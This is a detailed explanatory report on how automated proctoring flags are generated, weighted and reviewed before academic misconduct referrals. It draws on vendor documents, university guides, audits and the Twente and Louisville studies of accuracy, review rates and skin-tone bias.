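# How instructors and integrity offices review automated proctoring flags

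## From exam recording to misconduct referral

Online proctoring is the supervision, through webcam, microphone and screen, of exams that students take on their own computers, usually at home. Software records the session and flags moments that may break the exam's rules. A flag alone does not establish that a student cheated, so a reviewer (an instructor, a trained proctor or a member of central staff) has to look at the recording and judge whether there is reason for suspicion. If the reviewer still suspects cheating, a report may go to the office or panel that rules on academic misconduct.

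Online proctoring predates the pandemic, but its use grew in 2020. ProctorU, one of the largest vendors, started in 2008, according to *E-proctoring in theory and practice* (Giller, 2021), a review for Ireland's education quality agency. A 2020 poll cited in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?* (Coghlan, Miller and Paterson, 2020) found that 54 percent of educational institutions used such tools. The vendor Proctorio claimed more than 20 million exams that year, up from 4 million in 2019. Some exam bodies have since moved away from remote exams, though many universities still use online proctoring. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants has announced the withdrawal of its remote exams over security concerns, according to *Exam Integrity Under Growing Pressure as AI Changes Cheating Risks* (FE News, 2026).

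### Who watches the exam

Vendors categorize their services differently (Honorlock's *What Is Proctored Testing* lists six types). What happens to a flag depends mostly on who looks at it first, and when.

In live proctoring, a person watches during the exam and can speak to a student or stop the test. A single proctor may monitor 16 to 32 candidates, depending on the provider. Live proctoring comes closest to an exam hall, but it is also the most expensive arrangement and ties students to a fixed timetable. In a cheaper variant, which Proctorio (2021) described in a letter to six United States senators, software monitors the exam and alerts a human proctor, who then "pops in" to the session.

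When exams are recorded and reviewed later, students don't have to take them at a scheduled time. Trained staff at the vendor or the institution watch the recording afterwards and report what they find. In the University of Toronto's *Online Proctoring Workflow* (2020), for example, the vendor's staff did the review. Nobody can step in during the exam, even to tell a student that the camera has slipped.

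In software-only proctoring, the software records and flags exams, and the instructor gets the results directly, without a trained reviewer checking them first. Proctorio told the senators that the vast majority of its customers had chosen this version. Price is one likely reason. The University of Colorado Boulder paid $3.68 per user for a campus-wide licence in 2020–21, according to *Proctorio Review at CU-Boulder Report* (Casagrand, Myers and Szentkirályi, 2021). But instructors have to review the results themselves, and the arts and sciences courses that used the software at Boulder averaged 135 students each. ProctorU stopped selling software-only proctoring in 2021, while Proctorio still offers it.

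Product names don't reliably indicate which arrangement a student is in. The University of Illinois' *ProctorU* page lists Record+ as an automated tool but also describes live proctors reviewing the recording after the AI does.

### What reaches the reviewer

Reviewers work from exam recordings and activity logs. The rest of this section uses an ordinary example of each.

The first student sits a recorded exam and keeps glancing down at scratch paper that the instructor allows. Giller describes a ProctorU system that flags students when their eyes leave the screen more than twice in a minute, for four seconds each time. A student working out a long calculation on paper could easily do that.

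The second student takes a quiz without a camera in Canvas, a website through which universities run their courses. Halfway through, the student opens another page, and Canvas adds the entry "Stopped viewing the Canvas quiz-taking page" to its time-stamped log of the attempt. Chico State's *Interpreting the "Stopped Viewing the Quiz Page" Event in Canvas* warns instructors that the entry has many legitimate causes and should never count as definitive evidence on its own. Canvas's own guide, *How do I view a quiz log for a student?*, presents the logs as a way to investigate problems a student had with the quiz and says they are not meant for identifying cheating. Unlike a proctoring flag, the log entry doesn't mark the student's behavior as suspicious. Any suspicion comes from the instructor who reads it, though a flag and a log entry may both end up in the same misconduct file.

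### The steps from settings to sanction

The instructor or another exam administrator first chooses the **settings**: what to record, which behaviours to flag, and how much each behaviour should weigh in the suspicion level, the single rating that combines a session's measurements. With Proctorio, an instructor can give heavy weight to website visits and little to looking away from the screen, then reverse the two for the next exam. A student's suspicion level therefore depends partly on choices made before the exam. According to Proctorio's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which does not mention the weights, a page shown just before the exam discloses the recording and lockdown settings. The best time to object is before the exam, when a student whose disability or equipment will cause trouble can ask for different settings or another way of sitting it.

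**Recording** follows an identity check and, in some exams, a webcam sweep of the room. Students know at this stage that software is monitoring them, and some change their behavior. In interviews for *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025), one student described hurrying through tests so that the instructor would have fewer flags and a shorter file to review.

Flags appear during the exam or when the student submits it. With software-only proctoring, the instructor receives the recording, a list of marked moments and a ranking of students by suspicion level. The University of Pittsburgh tells students in its *Proctorio Student FAQ's* that the automated suspicion report goes to their instructor. Institutions control access to the recordings, so a student usually learns of a flag only if someone at the institution raises it.

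**Review** is the first point at which a person can dismiss the flag. Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ*, current as of September 2026, asks instructors to review the complete attempt and consider the exam's instructions, permitted materials, approved accommodations, technical faults and the context of the flagged moment. For the student with the scratch paper, checking the permitted materials should be enough to end the matter. But the reviewer has to make that check, and people who work with automated systems tend to follow the output instead of checking for themselves, a tendency known as automation bias.

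**Contact with the student** comes next if doubt remains. Doane University's *Online Proctored Exams* promises review within one to two days of submission and says that an instructor with questions will contact the student. This is often the student's first chance to explain, and many cases probably end here. Instructors at Boulder told Casagrand and colleagues that students confronted with the Proctorio material either gave a plausible explanation or admitted cheating, and that the instructors could then decide for themselves. The committee had no count of these conversations and acknowledged that enthusiasts for the software were over-represented among the people it met. Another problem is that an instructor who settles a case this way acts as both investigator and judge, and the student gets no hearing.

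**Referral** moves the case from the instructor to a conduct office, honor board or similar body. The instructor sends a formal report with the recording or log and any other evidence. Chico State directs instructors to its conduct procedures at this stage and tells them not to rely on the flag alone. The software doesn't enforce this, and instructors can refer many students at once. A Los Angeles lawyer who defends students told the Los Angeles Times (*Inside college AI cheating wars*, 2026) that she had seen several cases in which professors reported more than half a class for using AI. Her cases cover all kinds of AI accusations, including those about coursework, and she sees only students who hire a lawyer.

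At a **hearing**, a panel or a single officer weighs the evidence and decides whether misconduct took place. Procedures differ between institutions, but the student commonly receives notice of the allegation, sees at least a summary of the evidence and can reply to it. Students can also bring their own evidence, and the Los Angeles Times found that some now document every draft of their coursework in case they are accused. Exam-takers have less to offer because the institution holds the recording, and their best defence may be their scratch paper, if it has survived. Boulder's honor board members, who see the cases in which students deny cheating, said that Proctorio data could form part of a larger body of evidence but that they would be uncomfortable finding a student responsible on it alone.

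The **sanction** is a separate decision. It can range from a warning or a zero on the exam to suspension or expulsion. Most institutions allow some form of appeal, often on limited grounds such as a procedural error or new evidence.

### Who answers for a flag

Vendors maintain that the institution, not the software, makes the decision at every one of these steps. Proctorio made the strongest version of this claim, telling the senators that all its services, including those with human reviewers, "merely flag possible indications of exam integrity violations." It argued that its software could not make inaccurate determinations about cheating because it made no determinations at all. Proctorio's *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide* adds that the suspicion level is set to zero by default, so nobody is flagged until an administrator changes it.

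Leaving the decision to the instructor is partly justified. The instructor knows whether the exam allowed scratch paper, which the vendor does not, and can check a flag against the whole recording. Few critics would want the vendor to decide cases against students it has never met.

Critics say the same companies have sold their products on a different promise. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2020), filed with the attorney general of the District of Columbia, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) named five firms and argued that each claimed to detect academic dishonesty. In announcing the filing, EPIC (2020) alleged that the firms relied on opaque and unreliable AI tools and had made deceptive statements about their products. These were allegations, and this section cites no ruling that supports them. In 2021, the Electronic Frontier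 Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, collected examples of the marketing. ProctorU had offered "fully automated online proctoring," and Proctorio had promoted its automated suspicion ratings. EFF argued that a company cannot advertise detection when that helps sales and then blame schools when a flag turns out to be false. Such advertising continues. Another vendor, Talview, promises detection in the title of its press release *How AI Proctoring Detects Cheating in High-Stakes Exams* (2026), which also describes risk scores that put some sessions first in line for review.

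The two positions can both be true, since a product may detect signs of cheating and leave the finding of misconduct to someone else. But when the senators asked about accuracy, Proctorio replied by saying who makes the final decision. A flag for a missing face or a turned head can be wrong whoever decides. Proctorio acknowledged in the same letter that its face and gaze detection may not work when something significantly blocks the camera's view of the face. The ranking can also affect which sessions get reviewed, because an instructor with 135 sessions to get through will probably start at the top of the list and may never reach the bottom. The vendors' defence assumes that somebody does the review, and an institution that buys the software without providing time for reviewing has accepted a responsibility it can't carry out.

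### False flags, base rates and standards of proof

A false flag is a flag on a session in which the student broke no rule. A flag can therefore be false even when the software measured correctly. The student with the scratch paper did look down, but the flag is false because looking down was allowed. In other cases, the measurement is wrong. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Managing Assessment Security in Canvas*, testing has suggested that Canvas may log a student as having left the quiz page after 30 seconds without a mouse movement. A student reading a long question might not move the mouse for that long.

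The base rate is the share of all sessions in which cheating took place. Where cheating is rare, honest students are so numerous that even a low rate of error among them may yield more false flags than true ones. Nobody knows the base rate for a given exam, but surveys offer a rough idea. In a review by Newton and Essex, cited in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), 29.9 percent of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7 percent during it. The share of sessions could be a good deal lower, because a student who cheated in one exam out of ten counts the same as one who cheated in all ten. However, the reviewers thought underreporting was likely, which would mean that more students cheated than admitted it.

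The standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before finding misconduct. Universities mostly use one of two standards. Under the balance of probabilities, which Americans usually call the preponderance of the evidence, the panel must think it more likely than not that the student cheated. Under clear and convincing evidence, the panel must think it highly probable. Both are lower than the criminal courts' standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The choice can decide a case, because a panel that thinks guilt only slightly more likely than not must find against the student under the lower standard but clear them under the higher one.

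Both standards apply to the evidence as a whole, and a suspicion level measures neither of them, even though Proctorio expresses it as a percentage. In a sample gradebook that Giller reproduces, one session has a suspicion level of 57 percent based on a single abnormality. This does not mean there is a 57 percent chance that the student cheated, which would just satisfy the balance of probabilities. The figure depends on the weights the instructor chose and on how the student's behaviour compared with that of the rest of the class, and the software recalculates it if the instructor changes the weights after the exam.

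## What a flag is made from, and what a reviewer must know to read it

A suspicion level of 57 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what the software measured and how much each measurement counted. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) gives many of these details for one product. In an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, 30 computer science students took a test under Proctorio. Six had agreed to cheat, and five of the other 24 had agreed to act nervously while taking the test honestly. The researchers scored the recordings under several different settings, so their results show how much of a suspicion level comes from the student and how much from the chosen settings.

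### How Proctorio calculates a suspicion level

Proctorio takes eight measurements, which it calls frame metrics, from the images it captures: navigating away from the exam page, keystrokes, copying and pasting, resizing the browser, sound level, head and eye movement, a second face, and leaving the room. Each metric has a weight, and a profile is a saved set of weights and switches. The default profile at Twente gave seven of the metrics a weight of 1 and keystrokes a weight of 0, so typing did not raise anyone's suspicion level.

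The software also counts abnormalities, which are differences between one student's behavior and the group average. Instructors can turn each of the 15 abnormalities on or off but can't give them weights. The Twente default used only four: exam duration, start time, end time and a check for collusion.

An abnormality means that a student differed from the group, possibly for an innocent reason. For example, a student given extra time because of a disability will probably finish later than everyone else. The comparison can also miss cheating. Bergmans and colleagues noted that one cheater's head and eye movements did not differ enough from the other students'. The software calculates a baseline only for larger groups, according to a guide from TalTech, a technical university in Estonia.

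Proctorio combines the weighted metrics and the number of abnormalities into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, a level of up to 35 counts as low, 36 to 59 as medium, and 60 or more as high, but the institution can change these boundaries. Bergmans and colleagues don't give the formula. Texas State University describes the level to its instructors as a quick calculation that adds up the frames the software judged suspicious under the instructor's settings. That description is accurate but too incomplete for anyone to check a particular score by hand.

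### What instructors can change, and when

Proctorio has two groups of settings. The exam settings determine what the software records and blocks. They lock once the first student starts because, as Oregon State University explains to instructors, students shouldn't take the same exam under different conditions. The behavior settings, which contain the weights and abnormality switches, can be changed before, during and after the exam.

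Changing a weight doesn't change what Proctorio collects. According to Temple University's *Proctorio Best Practices and Recommended Settings* (2021), the software calculates every metric for every image, even if the setting is off. If an instructor gives head movement a weight of 0, Proctorio still has the measurements, so it can recalculate suspicion levels after the exam.

Instructors can have good reasons to change the weights behind a suspicion level. If half the class was looking down at permitted notes, an instructor can reduce the weight of head and eye movement to get a more useful ranking. But an instructor who already suspects a student can also adjust the weights until that student's level looks bad. A suspicion level in a referral therefore means little unless the instructor also reports the weights behind it and when they chose them.

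In a guide for exam administrators, Proctorio (2021) promised faculty "complete control over what is deemed suspicious behavior." Instructors who piloted the software at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in 2018 had found it difficult to control what was flagged. Englund (2018), in *Technology Evaluation Report*, interviewed all four instructors, and one could not find a setting that would flag students who left the camera's view. The closest options concerned head and eye movement, which the instructor had turned down because the exams were open-book. The Twente profiles include a separate metric for leaving the room, so Proctorio may have fixed this since.

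### The same recordings under three profiles

Besides the default profile, Bergmans and colleagues created two stricter ones. The audio profile raised the weight of sound level from 1 to 3 and turned on the abnormality for sound. The keystrokes profile raised keystrokes from 0 to 2 and copying and pasting from 1 to 2, and turned on five abnormalities for typing, copying and pasting, mouse movement, scrolling and clicking. All other settings stayed the same.

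There were 40 recordings because some students had to restart the test after technical problems. The table gives the suspicion level, band and rank of six of these recordings under each profile, where rank 1 is the most suspicious. The labels come from the paper.

| Recording | Default | Audio | Keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test30, honest | 37, medium, 10th | 60, high, 8th | 59, medium, 8th |
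| Test07, honest | 25, low, 23rd | 54, medium, 13th | 56, medium, 12th |
| Test08, honest but acting nervous | 39, medium, 7th | 53, medium, 14th | 61, high, 6th |
| Test13, honest | 36, medium, 13th | 46, medium, 25th | 58, medium, 11th |
| Test36, honest, first attempt | 51, medium, 1st | 69, high, 3rd | 59, medium, 8th |
| Test05, cheated using a virtual desktop | 13, low, 38th | 15, low, 40th | 37, medium, 38th |

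The same Test30 session moved from medium in the second column to high in the third because sound in the room counted for more. Test07's level more than doubled under either of the stricter profiles. The student in Test05 was cheating but stayed near the bottom of the list under all three profiles.

A session's rank can fall while its suspicion level rises. Test13 went up ten points under the audio profile but dropped from 13th to 25th, because other sessions rose more. Rank matters when reviewers look only at the top of the list. Bergmans and colleagues cite a recommendation from the technical university in Eindhoven that staff always review the top 20 percent, which would be eight of these 40 recordings. By that rule, a reviewer would watch Test08 under the default and keystrokes profiles but not under the audio profile.

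The stricter profiles also raised suspicion levels across the whole group, from an average of 30 under the default profile to 49 under audio and 51 under keystrokes. The default profile rated 26 recordings low, 14 medium and none high. Under audio, only three were low and nine were high, and under keystrokes, two were low and seven were high. The number of recordings with at least one abnormality rose from 11 under the default profile to 39 under keystrokes, so an instructor who saw only the keystrokes results might conclude that almost the whole class had behaved strangely.

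The researchers knew which students were cheating and designed the stricter profiles to catch them without catching honest ones. Even so, the high band under each stricter profile contained recordings from three honest students and three cheaters. An ordinary instructor adjusting the settings would not know who cheated, and so could not tell whether a new profile had separated the cheaters from everyone else or just changed the order of the recordings.

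### Whether current versions work the same way

Proctorio has changed somewhat since the Twente experiment, and its default may be different. Proctorio now describes the default as zero, whereas the lenient default at Twente gave one honest student a level of 51. Some institutions also recommend a preset. Temple, for example, considered Proctorio's "Recommended" settings more than acceptable and advised instructors not to use custom settings until they understood them. An instructor may therefore be using weights they didn't choose.

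The basic design seems to be the same. MeasureUp's *how to understand the proctoring report*, a help page from a company that uses Proctorio for its exams, still described adjustable weights and comparisons with the class in September 2025. YouTestMe's *How to Grade a Proctoring Report of Proctorio*, current in June 2026, shows reviewers a list of candidates with suspicion levels and an incident log for each. The University of Pittsburgh's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)*, current in August 2026, still warns that the exam profile locks after the first attempt. It isn't clear whether the formula has changed, so a score from 2021 may not be comparable with one from 2026.

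Other products have their own scales. Respondus Monitor, which at least 1,500 American universities use, gives each session a priority score of low, medium or high. It flags a missing face or a different person in the picture, but also a lost internet connection or a reduced video frame rate, so a bad connection alone can produce flags.

### What the common signals mean

A flag for **screen resizing** means that the browser window changed size or the screen had unusual dimensions. At Twente, some cheaters ran the exam in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), and Proctorio flagged their odd screen resolution. It also flagged many honest students for the same thing, so a reviewer would need other evidence to tell the two groups apart.

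**Sound** flags are hard to interpret because the software can detect a noise without establishing who made it or why. Bergmans and colleagues' reviewers found that some students had many sound flags because of noise outside, while students who cheated through audio calls got no sound flags. One of them had lowered the microphone's volume. A reviewer has to listen to the recording to find out whether it contains speech about the exam. Some institutions limit audio evidence from the start. Pittsburgh's guide, for example, refers to provost guidelines that restrict audio.

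**Gaze** flags record that a student's head or eyes moved, which can happen for many reasons. The Twente reviewers saw students flagged for being restless or for working out an answer on paper, like the student with the scratch paper in the previous section. Laptop cameras usually show a student from the chest up, so the reviewer can see that the student looked down but not what they were looking at. Scanning the room before the exam didn't help much at Twente, because students moved the camera too fast or didn't show their desks. When a student looks down, the recording may not show whether they cheated, and the reviewer will learn more from the exam's rules on notes than from watching it again.

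The UBC instructors had similar experiences with Proctorio, which sometimes reported very high suspicion levels for most of a class. One instructor said this "gave me a fright the first time." After checking the recordings, the instructors attributed the high levels to ordinary movements, which one described as "fidgeting not cheating." None of the four found any evidence of cheating. They could change the settings afterwards to reduce false flags, but they struggled to do so without losing flags they wanted.

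An **undetected face** flag means the software did not find a face in the picture. The student may have left the room, or they may have rested their head on a hand, leaned too close to the camera or sat in front of a window. If the recording shows the student's face, that explains the flag, but a reviewer who reads only the number of flags won't see this.

### Skin tone and sex

Face detection fails more often for some people than for others. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), a University of Louisville study, measured the difference using Respondus Monitor reports on about 357 students from four large science courses in fall 2020. The study sorted the students into three groups by skin tone, based on photographs they took at the start of the exam.

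Students with darker skin received an average of 6.07 flags per exam, compared with 1.91 for those with medium skin and 1.19 for those with lighter skin. The software detected their faces for 78 percent of the exam, compared with 87 percent for students with medium skin and 92 percent for those with lighter skin. Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to have a medium or high priority score. Men and women had similar results on most measures, but among groups divided by both skin tone and sex, women with the darkest skin generally had the worst results.

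The researchers watched 298 recordings to see whether differences in behavior could explain the gaps. They found no significant differences by skin tone in signs of possible cheating, background noise or moving out of the picture. Lighter-skinned students were slightly more likely to be lit from the front, but the researchers doubted that this could account for such large gaps. They saw possible cheating in only 12 recordings, and the software had rated eight of those low priority.

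The study covers one product at one university, and the darker-skinned group had only 41 students, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Several of the measures also depend on face detection, so they don't independently confirm each other. Still, the pattern is clear enough to matter to reviewers, because sorting by priority score puts more darker-skinned students at the top of the list, and a student with six missing-face flags may have done exactly what a student with one did.

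### What activity logs leave out

Reviewers who work from activity logs don't have a recording to check. The "stopped viewing" entry in Canvas covers closing the tab, opening a new one and going to another program. It contains only a status and a time, so an instructor can't tell whether the student looked up an answer or dismissed a software update. A 2019 copy of the Canvas guide listed the 30 seconds of inactivity that Pittsburgh warns about as a possible cause of the entry, but the newer text leaves it out.

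Entries can also contradict each other. Kljenkins1's question on Canvas's user forum, *View Log in the "Classic Quiz" section*, includes part of a log in which a student stops viewing the quiz at 3:08, answers a question at 3:14 and returns to the quiz at 3:17. Taken literally, this means the student answered a question on a page they weren't viewing. The quiz may have been next to another window, or Canvas may have recorded the return late. In either case, the times don't reliably show what the student was doing.

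Some log entries don't come from the student. When a student answers one question, Canvas automatically saves the others, and the log may then show several types of question, such as matching and fill-in-the-blank, as answered at the beginning of the quiz. An instructor who doesn't know this might think the student had the answers in advance, but opening the entry shows that the saved answer is empty. Software on the student's computer can also alter the record. UBC Faculty of Forestry's *Tipsheet for Canvas Quiz Log* (2021) includes screenshots of how a browser's translation feature can translate an answer the student typed in English, and the student then submits the translated version.

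Canvas does not intend its logs for identifying cheating. A copy of its guide from February 2025 advises instructors with concerns to contact their institution's misconduct office. Canvas keeps the logs for only six months, so a student who wants to challenge an entry should ask for the log early.

Universities have passed on Canvas's warning with varying firmness. University System of New Hampshire's *Canvas (myCourses): Using Course Data for Academic Integrity Concerns* is as cautious as Chico State about relying on the data alone. University of Saskatchewan's *Understanding Canvas Quiz Logs* (2025) recommends using the logs together with other data where possible, even for technical problems. Temple University's *Review Quiz Logs* suggests that logs can help instructors work out whether a student left the quiz to look at a website or notes. It calls them a good way to ensure that students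 stay on the quiz page, but adds that they can't guarantee that there was dishonesty. An instructor who followed Temple's advice would be using the logs in a way that Canvas advises against.

In 2021, Dartmouth's medical school accused 17 students of cheating on remote exams, based on Canvas activity data that seemed to show them opening course material during the exams. But a phone or laptop that is still logged in to Canvas can request course pages when nobody is using it. The school eventually dropped the cases, and its dean apologized to the students.

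### Who learns to read flags

Much of the published guidance for instructors explains how to operate the software. Pittsburgh's guide covers installing the extension and setting up exam profiles. Texas State's explains that the software lists students from the highest suspicion level, in red, to the lowest, in green, so that instructors can quickly scan a class. TalTech's goes a little further, with the example of a student whose identity document Proctorio has marked in red. A closer look shows that the student held up a petrol station customer card. The example teaches instructors to check the recording, but a customer card is much easier to interpret than a glance at the desk.

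All the instructors in the UBC pilot considered training important, but their satisfaction with it varied. Englund concluded that they could have used more guidance on choosing settings and interpreting flags. The pilot involved only four instructors at one university in 2018, so it doesn't show what happens elsewhere, and some universities may offer workshops that don't appear in their public guides. There doesn't seem to be a published survey of how many instructors have learned to interpret flags, or any test of whether such training makes them more accurate.

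Professional proctors who seek certification have a clearer standard to meet. According to the National College Testing Association's *Proctor Certification Candidate Handbook*, candidates need at least a year of experience administering tests and must pass a two-hour, 100-question exam on professional knowledge, preparing the test, admitting test takers, proctoring, and closing procedures. Proctors must recognize potentially problematic behavior, know when to intervene, and write time-stamped reports of irregularities. However, the association acknowledges that no degree or professional training program standardizes the job, and it doesn't offer a course for its own exam. Coghlan and colleagues also note that proctors vary in professionalism and expertise.

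The certification wouldn't fully prepare someone to review flags either. Its task list describes someone who watches the exam live, notices a problem and can act on it, and doesn't mention reviewing recordings after an exam or evaluating automated flags. An instructor with software-only proctoring starts with a flag and has to work out, often days later, what the student was doing. Experience as a professional proctor would probably help with this different task, especially in knowing how often honest students fidget.

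Englund suggested another arrangement, in which the university trains support staff to review the recordings and pass only the genuinely suspicious cases to instructors. These reviewers would see far more sessions than any one instructor and could learn how each setting affects the results. But they would not know whether a particular exam allowed scratch paper, so the instructor would still have to tell them the rules before they started.

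## How many flags are reviewed, and how recordings are watched

The University of Iowa already had something close to the arrangement Englund suggested. Its Distance and Online Education department offered to review Proctorio alerts for instructors. Miller (2020), in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, reported that auditors for the Board of Regents, which governs the state's public universities, found that 73 percent of instructors in fall 2019 online courses had declined the help. Only 14 percent of the alerts in their courses were reviewed. Where instructors had accepted the help, the department reviewed more than 90 percent.

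Instructors chose for themselves, so this isn't a clean comparison. Those who declined may have cared less about the alerts, or looked at a few and decided the rest were noise. But the department's staff reviewed alerts because it was their job, and differences between instructors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Neither Miller's article nor the Iowa Board of Regents' summary in *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020) defines a review, so the 14 percent may include an instructor who opened a recording for ten seconds.

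The auditors worried that misconduct "may go undetected" and wanted a process to hold instructors accountable for alerts they didn't review. The university made departmental review the default for instructors using Proctorio. If every instructor kept the default, the department would be reviewing for nearly four times as many instructors as before. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2022) marks the follow-up as closed, which suggests the auditors accepted the university's response, but it gives no new review rate.

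The University of Iowa now uses Honorlock and, according to its *Proctored Exam Support* page, still offers "integrity review" for online and hybrid courses. Under the university's *Guidelines for using Honorlock through Spring 2026*, students are to explain any incident to their instructor in writing, and the instructor considers the explanation together with their own review.

### What happened to the 14 percent

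Inside Higher Ed misstated the Iowa figure in 2021 when it reported that only 14 percent of faculty members were analyzing their Proctorio results. The auditors' 14 percent was the share of alerts reviewed in courses whose instructors had declined help. The reported version would mean that 86 percent of instructors never looked at their results. The auditors' figure leaves open the much less alarming possibility that most instructors checked the worst few alerts and skipped the others.

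The combined rate for all the courses must also have been higher than 14 percent. If every instructor had the same number of alerts, it would be about 35 percent. The real figure depends on how many alerts each of the two groups had, which the published accounts don't include.

### ProctorU's figure and its change of business

ProctorU (2021) likewise reported in a May press release that the schools and testing bodies it served were reviewing only about 11 percent of the sessions its software had tagged as suspicious. The company gave this as one reason for ending its software-only service, along with the risk of unfairly implicating students and the work the service left to instructors.

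Accounts of ProctorU's figure also differ in what they count. Scott McFarland, the company's chief executive, wrote in Times Higher Education that institutions were reviewing 11 percent of the sessions ProctorU had recorded, which would include sessions without any flags. Jarrod Morgan, a founder of the company, told Inside Higher Ed that about 10 percent of faculty members reviewed the video. The release contains no data that would settle whether the figure refers to flagged sessions, recorded sessions or faculty members, and it doesn't give the number of sessions, the period or the definition of a review.

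ProctorU also had a commercial interest in the result, because a finding that customers don't review their own recordings gives them a reason to buy its human proctoring services. Morgan described the software-only option as cheaper, so customers who switched to human proctors would presumably pay more. The company gave Inside Higher Ed the story on condition that the publication not ask anyone else for comment until the day of the announcement.

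There are still reasons to take the 11 percent figure seriously. ProctorU was admitting that a product it had sold to many colleges didn't work as intended, and it stopped selling it. The Iowa auditors, who had no product to sell, found a similar rate among instructors left to do their own reviewing. It seems safe to conclude that many instructors reviewed few flags, though the exact percentage is less certain.

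Under the new arrangement, Higher Ed Dive reported, a trained proctor and one other person have to verify suspicious behavior before the instructor receives a report. McFarland wrote that involving a proctor leaves instructors with 85 percent fewer flagged incidents, but he offered no evidence that proctors weren't also discarding real cheating. A proctor's involvement doesn't remove all the false flags either. Tufts University's *For Instructors* guide to ProctorU, which describes both the software and a human proctor noting incidents, says that most of the flagged actions are false positives. For example, a student who closes the ProctorU session before logging out of Canvas gets a low-priority incident report.

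### The hours a review takes

Suppose 150 students take a 90-minute exam. Watching every recording in full would take 225 hours, or more than five and a half 40-hour weeks. Watching them all at double speed would take over 112 hours. An instructor who followed the Eindhoven recommendation to review the top 20 percent would still need 45 hours to watch those 30 recordings in full.

ProctorU estimated that reviewing a 60-minute exam for a class of 150 can take nine hours. That allows 3.6 minutes per student, enough to watch about 6 percent of the footage. In Times Higher Education, McFarland described this as reviewing an exam "properly" and put the time at more than nine hours, but even ten hours would allow only four minutes per student. ProctorU's estimate for a thorough review therefore assumes that reviewers skip nearly all the footage the software didn't flag.

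For *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams* (2021), Li, Xu and colleagues worked with five university teachers in Hong Kong for six months. All five considered it almost impossible to review every video by hand. One pointed out that an exam may last two or three hours and involve hundreds of students. Another called the work dull but said it "needs 120% concentration."

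Some universities have nevertheless given this work back to instructors. Florida State University's *Academic Integrity* (2021) guide explains that in summer 2021 the university's testing center stopped evaluating Honorlock recordings for signs of dishonesty. Instructors who kept using the software had to review the recordings themselves. Iowa moved the work in the opposite direction within about a year of this change.

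### What the Twente reviewers caught

The low review rates would matter less if review worked well when it happened. The best test of this is still the Twente experiment, where the researchers knew which students had cheated.

Bergmans and colleagues invited all of the roughly 720 students in the computer science bachelor's program to take part, and 30 volunteered. The researchers paid them as teaching assistants and wrote a test on a first-year subject the students had already taken. The grade had no consequences. The students took the test in Remindo, the university's digital testing application, on its strictest setting, which required a full-screen browser and allowed no other tabs or programs.

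The researchers asked six students to cheat without being caught. These students chose their own methods, knew who the other cheaters were and could plan together. The researchers asked them to concentrate on technical methods, because an earlier informal trial had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect old-fashioned cheat sheets. They asked another five students, chosen at random, to take the test honestly but move, look around and mutter more than usual. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

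Six staff members then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer for each student. They didn't know which role each student had, but they could see the suspicion levels and the moments Proctorio had marked. They were supposed to watch the whole recording if the level was above 30, click on every peak Proctorio showed if it was between 21 and 30, and make only a spot check if it was 20 or below. By these rules, they had to watch half of the 40 recordings in full.

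The next table shows what the rules required for each cheater, using the highest suspicion level the student reached under the default profile.

| Student | Method | Level | Required viewing | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test02 | Voice call with the microphone turned down | 36 | Whole recording | No |
| Test05 | Virtual machine with websites, messages and notes open | 13 | Spot check | No |
| Test06 | Virtual machine, web searches | 37 | Whole recording | No |
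| Test18 | Voice call on a second desktop, with a friend looking up answers | 48 | Whole recording | Yes |
| Test33 | Paper notes, and a phone to contact a friend and look up answers | 25 | Marked peaks | No |
| Test34 | Virtual machine and virtual keyboard, web searches | 25 | Marked peaks | No |

Proctorio put none of the six cheaters or the 24 honest students in the high band. The reviewers caught one cheater and also suspected one honest student. The cheater they caught had been locked out of Proctorio several times while trying to switch screens and had to restart the test repeatedly, which may have made her easier to notice.

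Three of the cheaters reached Proctorio's medium band, but so did several honest students, and an honest student had the highest level of all. The researchers also tried to build a separate profile for each cheater that would bring that student into the top 20 percent, but found no combination of settings that worked for three of the six. Test02 and Test06 reached the top 20 percent under the audio or keystrokes profile, but their reviewers had cleared both, so a better ranking alone wouldn't have been enough to catch them.

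The reviewers also abandoned the viewing rules once they began watching the recordings. They found it so boring to watch an entire session that they couldn't concentrate for long, and all of them switched to clicking the highlights in the incident report. They were staff members in a study and had an average of five students each. An instructor with 150 students has even more reason to do the same. Proctorio generated the highlights, so a reviewer who watched only those would see what the software had marked and little of what it had missed.

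Watching the full recordings might not have helped much. A webcam can't show a virtual machine, and the notes and phone that Test33 used could have been below the camera's view. The experiment didn't measure how well people do when they watch whole recordings, because its reviewers stopped doing so.

### How much six cheaters can tell

Six cheaters are too few to establish that Proctorio's sensitivity, the share of cheaters it detects, is very close to zero, as Bergmans and colleagues concluded. The reviewers caught one of the six, which gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, of less than 1 percent to 64 percent. The software caught none, which gives an interval of zero to 46 percent.

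The reviewers' rate of false suspicion is equally uncertain. Their one false suspicion in 24 is a rate of about 4 percent, with an interval from 0.1 to 21 percent. In a class of 150 honest students, a 4 percent rate would put about six under suspicion, and a 21 percent rate more than 30.

These calculations treat the six cheaters as separate tests, which overstates the evidence, because the students planned together and several chose similar methods. They were also computer scientists whom the researchers had asked to use technical tricks. A history student who searches for an answer on a phone may be easier to catch, though the earlier trial with cheat sheets gives little reason to expect this. The cheaters also had no grades at stake, so they may have been calmer than students who cheat in real exams.

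The evidence supports only the conclusion that skilled students who planned their cheating mostly got past both the software and reviewers who relied on its highlights. How often ordinary cheaters do so is unknown.

### Ignored flags and accusations without viewing

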